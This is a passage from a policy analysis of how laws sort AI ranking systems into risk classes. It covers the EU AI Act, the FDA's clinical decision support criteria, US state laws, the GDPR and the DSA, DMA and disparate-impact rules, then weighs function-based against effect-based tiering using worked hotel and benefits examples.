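The American rule on clinical software treats a list as a reason for lighter regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and in 2016 Congress removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which software qualifies. It has to meet four criteria:

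1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or provides recommendations.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for those recommendations, so that the maker doesn't intend the professional to rely mainly on them.

The third criterion matters most for rankers. In slides on the 2026 guidance, the FDA says the software may provide information and options to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". It also may not aim to replace the professional's judgement. The FDA therefore accepts influence on a decision, whereas a system that materially influences the outcome cannot qualify for the EU's exemptions.

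The previous guidance, from 2022, made a sharper distinction. As quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), it treated software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". Software could therefore avoid regulation as a device if it listed three suitable antibiotics, but not if it named only the best one. An FDA page based on that guidance gives lists of preventive, diagnostic or treatment options as examples of what non-device software can provide. This distinction resembles the ladder of automation, where suggesting one option ranks above offering several.

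Ranking the list doesn't normally change this. According to the CITI Program, which provides research training, the 2026 guidance includes prioritised lists of treatments or diagnoses among its examples of what typically meets the third criterion. A list that ranks the best treatment fourth would meet the criterion as easily as one that ranks it first.

The 2022 rule also created an awkward incentive. If only one drug suited a patient, a developer could try to avoid regulation by adding a second drug that no doctor should prescribe. The second drug might also work as a decoy, making the first look better than it was.

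In January 2026 the FDA dropped the sentence about single outputs. If "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion". The software is still legally a device, but the agency doesn't plan to enforce the device rules against it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't changed its reading of the statute and doesn't explain how developers should judge when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate.

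This removes the reason to pad a list of options, but it leaves developers with a difficult judgement. A program that recommends one antibiotic may benefit from the new policy if every alternative would be unsafe, but may not if a second drug would be nearly as good. Doctors could reasonably disagree about which is the case.

The fourth criterion is the FDA's main protection against doctors trusting the software too much. It depends on what the maker intends and what the software shows, so it doesn't require evidence that doctors check its output. The trial in Pakistan suggests that even doctors trained to use AI may not check well enough. The mammogram software that misled radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment would fail the first criterion in any case, because it analyses images.

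The exclusion also depends on who reads the list. It covers software for health professionals, so a program that gave patients a ranked list of possible diagnoses wouldn't qualify, even if the list were the same as one shown to a doctor.

### California, Colorado and the GDPR

Other laws sort systems by how much a person contributes to the decision. California has two sets of rules that treat the same software differently. The privacy rules, which businesses must follow by 1 January 2027, apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Software is exempt if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The rules also exclude advertising.

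California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover any automated system that makes a decision about employment or "facilitates human decision making". They therefore cover a CV ranker used by a diligent recruiter, although the privacy rules do not. The added burden on employers is limited, because the employment rules mainly apply existing discrimination law to such software and require employers to keep records for four years.

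The AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 covered systems that made consequential decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan, or were a "substantial factor" in making them. An output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. A ranked list of job applicants would easily meet that definition, whoever made the final choice. Hotel rankings would not be covered, because booking a holiday room isn't a consequential decision under the law. Legislators later postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 and debated replacing it, so the 2024 wording may not apply today.

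The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, uses a much narrower word, "solely". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the article covers almost no presentation-only systems, since someone else always makes the choice.

The Court of Justice read the article more broadly in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise both companies might have escaped responsibility for the automated part. According to the German court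 that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

The judgment was about credit scores, but its reasoning extends naturally to a ranked list of job applicants. If a recruiter contacts the top 25 people and rejects the other 475 unread, the ranking effectively determines those 475 rejections. The argument is weaker if the recruiter also runs separate searches, as Jobindex's recruiters do. Under this test, the same ranker could therefore be covered at one company but not at another, and its supplier can't always know in advance which kind of recruiter will buy it.

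### The case for sorting by function

Under the AI Act, a provider of hiring software must determine the system's class, and therefore its own duties, before putting the system on the market. At that point nobody has evidence about the system's effects in use, but the provider knows what it built the system to do.

Waiting for evidence would also expose many people to a faulty system. Suppose a program shortlists 5.5% of men and 4.5% of equally qualified women. An auditor would need about 7,400 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance. With 500 applicants per vacancy, split evenly between men and women, that would take about 30 vacancies. A small employer might take years to fill that many, and the women who missed out in the meantime would probably never find out why.

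Sorting by function also takes little effort. A hotel site's operator only has to compare the site's purpose with the list in Annex III. The Commission argues that an exhaustive list spares most systems, even within the eight areas, from unnecessary burdens. Sorting by effect would require data that the ranking system's operator usually holds, an agreed basis for comparison and a lot of expert time.

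Experts may also disagree about harm, as the economists who studied Expedia's rankings did even when they used the same data. Their conclusions about the harm to travellers depended on how they modelled scrolling and hotels' prices. If a system's risk class depended on such assumptions, lawyers would have many grounds to dispute it.

Predictability is perhaps the strongest argument for sorting by function. A function-based class is the same in every EU country and normally stays the same when the model is updated. A ranker's effects can change even when the ranker doesn't, as happened in the mock shop when Google updated Gemini. A firm can't reasonably plan around a class based on effects if it changes whenever someone else updates an AI agent.

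The obvious drawback of sorting by function is that it fits some cases poorly. Under the EU AI Act, a café that uses software to rank 12 applicants for a waiter's job is using a high-risk system, while a feed that hundreds of millions of people read every day is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can correct some of this, because the Act calls for a yearly review of the list and lets the Commission add uses that meet the conditions in Article 7.

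When laws sort AI systems by function, lawmakers still consider effects, but they estimate them once for a whole category instead of for each system. This works well if the systems in a category carry similar risks, as CV rankers plausibly do, but less well for hotel rankings. A site that charges every hotel the same commission and a site that sells higher positions perform the same function but have quite different incentives.

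### Five rankers under five sets of rules

The table applies these tests to five rankers. The Colorado column uses the 2024 wording, and the GDPR column assumes courts would extend the SCHUFA reasoning to ranked lists. "Unlikely" means no rule clearly excludes the ranker, but the words that decide whether the law applies don't seem to fit it. For the list of treatments, the EU result depends on the product-safety route, and Colorado's 2024 law exempted some recommendations that a health professional has to act on.

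| What the ranker orders | EU AI Act | FDA | California | Colorado | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels for a traveller | Not high-risk | Not relevant | Not covered | Not covered | Unlikely |
| Posts in a social media feed | Not high-risk unless meant to influence votes | Not relevant | Not covered | Not covered | Unlikely |
| Applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | Not relevant | Employment rules apply; privacy rules apply only without proper human review | Covered if the ranking can alter the outcome | Covered if the recruiter draws strongly on the ranking |
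| Vacancies for a jobseeker | Not high-risk if the jobseeker controls the tool | Not relevant | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Treatments for a doctor | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Privacy rules apply only without proper human review | Possibly covered | Possibly covered if the doctor draws strongly on the ranking |

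## How systems could be sorted by effect

Effect-based tiering sorts systems into risk classes by the measured or expected effects of their use. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it could put a hotel site that sells higher positions in its rankings in a different class from one that doesn't.

For a ranker, the main calculation is a multiplication:

total loss = number of choices × share of choices that the ranking makes worse × average loss per worse choice

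A site can easily count the choices people make on it. The share of those choices that the ranking changed is harder to find, because it depends on what people would have chosen from a different list. The average loss per changed choice is harder still to find, because it depends on what the option they chose and the one they would have chosen were worth to them.

The total also leaves out who bears the loss and whether they can undo it. A traveller with a mediocre room may be able to cancel for free, but a job applicant no recruiter contacted can't reopen a vacancy that someone else has filled. The formula also omits hotels that lose bookings, and an auditor can't simply add their losses to the total because other hotels gain those bookings.

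### Two invented systems

In one invented example, a hotel site handles 10 million bookings a year, and its ranking diverts 2% of them to hotels worth $5 less to the traveller. In another, a benefits agency uses software to reclaim overpayments from 1,000 people without human review, and the software wrongly takes $2,000 each from 5% of them.

| Measure | Hotel ranker | Automatic decision system | Which looks worse |
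|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $1 million | $100,000 | Ranker |
| People who lose money | 200,000 | 50 | Ranker |
| Average loss per case handled | 10 cents | $100 | Decision system |
| Loss to each person harmed | $5 | $2,000 | Decision system |
| Losses above $1,000 | 0 | 50 | Decision system |

The system that only presents options does ten times as much harm as the one that decides, measured by total loss. Many people would still call the agency's software worse, because losing $2,000 can mean missing the rent, while losing $5 changes almost no one's life.

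The ranker causes 4,000 losses of $5 for every $2,000 loss that the software causes. The order therefore reverses if one $2,000 loss is worse than 4,000 losses of $5. Because $2,000 is only 400 times $5, a regulator who wanted to reverse the order would have to treat the larger loss as more than 4,000 times as bad as the smaller one, which is more than ten times the ratio of their dollar values.

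One reason to give it extra weight is that a dollar matters more to people who have less. A common formula measures welfare by the logarithm of a person's savings. If everyone in the example has $2,500 in savings, losing $2,000 is about 800 times as bad as losing $5, and the ranker still does about five times as much harm as the agency's software. If the travellers have $50,000 each and the benefit claimants $2,500, a claimant's loss is about 16,000 times as bad as a traveller's, and the agency's software does about four times as much harm as the ranker.

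If half of the wronged claimants get their money back on appeal, the software's total falls to $50,000. Few travellers would appeal over $5 even if they knew they had lost it, so the smaller losses are more likely to be permanent.

### What the ranker's owner can measure

The owner can estimate how many choices a ranking changes by running a randomised test:

1. Choose a comparison, such as the same ranking without the part of the score that rewards a higher commission.
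2. Show the comparison to a random share of visitors and the normal ranking to the rest.
3. Compare which hotels the two groups book, what they pay, and how often they cancel or complain.

Suppose hotels that pay extra commission get 30% of bookings under the normal ranking and 28% under the comparison. The ranking then changed the outcome for at least 2% of bookings. The true share could be higher, because some travellers may have switched in the opposite direction and cancelled out part of the difference. No traveller sees both lists, so the test can't identify which travellers switched.

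A test with random order can shuffle only part of the page. *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011) describes a search engine that, for part of its traffic, shuffled only the top four results, which can appear in 24 orders. The shuffling showed how position affected clicks. It also showed that the engine's own order was reasonably good, since pages it had scored higher got more clicks on average than lower-scored pages in the same positions.

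An owner can also use past records to simulate a different order, as *Managing Congestion in Two-Sided Platforms* (2023) does for a room-rental site. This avoids showing anyone a worse list, but the simulation assumes that users would make the same number of searches, clicks and requests whatever the order, so it can't detect people who would give up and leave.

Neither method directly measures the loss per changed choice. A booking record shows which hotel a traveller picked, but not how much they would have preferred another. Prices and later reviews help, but the owner also needs a model of travellers' tastes, and economists have disagreed about such models for Expedia.

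### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers outside the company can't change its ranking, but they can use a browser extension to rearrange what volunteers see, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to these experiments, notes that simple keyword matching is sometimes enough to pick out the posts to move. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the extension can only rearrange items that the site has already sent.

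Position effects also give outsiders a minimum estimate of a firm's influence. *Performative Power* (2022) defines performative power as a firm's ability to change people's behaviour through its algorithm. If the firm can swap two neighbouring items, its power over clicks is at least as large as the effect of that swap. The paper applies this to an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from second place to first added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase from about 23 to 28 clicks per thousand views.

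This calculation assumes that one user's clicks don't affect another's. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that investigators can sometimes estimate the effect from existing data, so an experiment isn't always necessary. But the calculation measures influence, not harm. Moving an advertisement up might help the people who click on it, so an outsider would still need evidence about what they gained or lost.

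### Article 7 of the AI Act

The European Commission must already consider effects when deciding whether to add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list. Under Article 7(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, it must consider a system's purpose and how widely people use it or are likely to. A new use must pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

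Securiti's *Article 7* summarises further criteria, including whether the people at risk are in a weak position relative to the system's user, whether existing law already protects them, and whether the outcome can be reversed. These criteria closely match the parts of an effect test.

However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* also requires a new use to fall within an area already listed in Annex III. Hotel ranking doesn't, so the Commission couldn't add it under this power even if a test found $1 billion of harm. EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act instead.

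The Commission can also remove uses from the list when their risk no longer justifies listing them. It removes whole categories of use, so a supplier whose CV ranker is unusually fair can't rely on this power to get its own product into a lower class.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks from their recommender systems. What each one has to do therefore depends on its likely effects.

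In May 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and hadn't properly assessed how its recommender systems could spread illegal products. An independent organisation bought products from the site for the investigation, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests.

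The Commission fined Temu for assessing its risks badly. It didn't have to estimate how many unsafe chargers people bought because of Temu's recommendations, as an effect test would require. It did consider the number of affected users when setting the size of the fine.

A more direct challenge to ranking concerns TikTok's main feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission objects that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can still respond.

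On 3 December the European Commission also made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says these advertisements generated billions of impressions in the EU, and that Meta didn't properly assess how severe or likely the risk was. Severity and probability are central to an effect test, but impressions measure only exposure. Estimating the loss would also require knowing how many people paid the scammers, and how much.

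Approved researchers could help fill such gaps, because the Act lets them request non-public data from these large platforms. The process has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team's request for TikTok data, submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Irish regulators rejected the request in February 2026 because it failed five of seven conditions. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the rejection.

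### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, large platforms that the European Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and users. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other firms. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in its search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently than those of competitors. The €890 million includes a separate fine concerning Google's app store.

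Google's parent company, Alphabet, objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm to competitors, suppliers or users. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026), the Commission replied that it had no duty to investigate harm when deciding how serious the breach was. The Act also requires the gatekeeper to show that its compliance measures work.

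In the older Google Shopping case, brought under competition law, the Commission had to show at least potential effects on competition. The EU has since moved away from testing effects for this kind of ranking. A rule based on a firm's size and conduct is easier to enforce, but proving a breach doesn't establish whether travellers got worse hotels.

The Act also leaves many ranking decisions unregulated. Franck and Peitz observe that it constrains recommender design without regulating recommendation power as such. The ban on favouring one's own services wouldn't by itself stop a booking site from favouring whichever hotel pays the most, although the Act's duty to rank on fair conditions might.

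### Disparate-impact law in the United States

American employment law has used a form of effect test since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Under the disparate-impact rule, a hiring practice can be illegal if it excludes one group disproportionately, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative that would have excluded fewer people.

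Federal agencies have traditionally used the four-fifths rule as a first check, treating a practice as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The hypothetical program that shortlisted 5.5% of men and 4.5% of women would narrowly pass, because 4.5/5.5 is 82%. At Jobindex, the software's top recommendations gave women 70% of men's chance of selection, while recruiters who used the list gave them 85%. If the rule applied there, an auditor would flag the software's recommendations but not the recruiters' final choices.

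In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement. Job applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But they may have to gather the evidence without an agency's help, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the hiring software treated other applicants.

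### Difficulties with measuring effects

Nobody can measure a system's effects before anyone uses it. A gradual launch mostly solves this problem for a hotel ranker. If the invented site showed its ranking to 1% of travellers for a year, they would lose about $10,000 in total, and the site would have 100,000 bookings to study. A small trial is less acceptable for software that takes $2,000 from people by mistake, so rules that apply before launch make more sense for that software.

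It is hard to settle whether a ranking does more harm than an alternative would. Franck and Peitz separate four questions: how visibility affects choices, what the alternative ranking should be, why the platform treats offers differently, and whether this treatment causes the suspected harm. An experiment can measure how visibility affects choices without answering the other three questions. The effect can even reverse once sellers adjust their prices.

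A regulator could narrow the dispute by choosing what a ranking is compared with. If a site sells higher positions, the regulator might require it to test its ranking against a version that ignores those payments. This would show how the payments affect travellers' choices, though not whether the ranking is good overall.

Measurement also costs small firms more for each customer. A site needs about 16,000 bookings, split evenly between the two rankings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 28% in the earlier test. The invented site gets that many in about 14 hours, while a site with 20 bookings a day would need more than two years. If that small site also diverted 2% of its bookings, at a loss of $5 each, its travellers would lose only about $730 a year in total, so exempting it would do little harm.

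The same exemption would be riskier for hiring software. A café with 12 applicants can't tell whether its software discriminates, but thousands of cafés may use the same product. The supplier could combine their results, so it makes more sense to require the supplier to run the test.

A firm can also meet a target without helping anyone, as the gaps in Meta's settlement showed. PPC Land reports that Google can comply with the Digital Markets Act by giving competitors the same prominence as its own services or by removing that prominence from its own. Removing a useful hotel map would make the ranking more equal but might leave travellers worse off. A regulator could guard against this by checking whether travellers are worse off, as well as whether the gap between services has closed.

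### A mixed scheme

Function and effect can do different jobs in the same scheme. To keep the advantages of a fixed list, function would set a provisional class before launch. Measured effects could then move a system up or down:

1. The provider assigns the system a provisional class from a list of uses, much as under the AI Act.
2. Once the system reaches a certain number of people, its owner has to measure its effects against a comparison that the regulator has chosen.
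3. The system moves up if it causes either a large total loss or more than a few grave losses.
4. It moves down only if the evidence rules out losses above both limits.
5. The class stays fixed for a year, unless there is an emergency.

Suppose the limits are $500,000 in total losses or 20 losses above $1,000. The invented hotel ranker would start in a low class and move up because its losses total $1 million. The benefits software would start in a high class and stay there because it caused 50 losses above $1,000. With both limits, no one has to decide how many $5 losses are as bad as one $2,000 loss, though someone still has to set the limits.

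If the hotel site then changed its ranking, a new test might show that 0.5% of bookings were diverted, with a margin of error from 0.2% to 0.8%. At $5 per diverted booking, the loss would be between $100,000 and $400,000. Even $400,000 is below the limit, so the site could move down again. An imprecise test wouldn't be enough, which gives the owner a reason to collect good data.

The owner might still prefer not to measure a system's effects. The regulator could therefore put a large site that refused to measure in a higher category by default, and could have outsiders repeat some of the tests. Similarly, in the Dutch ruling on Meta's job ads, evidence of a skewed audience was enough to make the company explain itself.

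Such a scheme would cost more to run than a fixed list and would make a firm's duties less predictable. It would also work better for hotels than for social media feeds, since there is no agreed price for a teenager's distress or a voter's changed opinion. For feeds, a regulator could count how many people see harmful material and how seriously it affects them, without putting a price on either. It would then have to decide how many mildly affected users should count as much as one who is seriously harmed.
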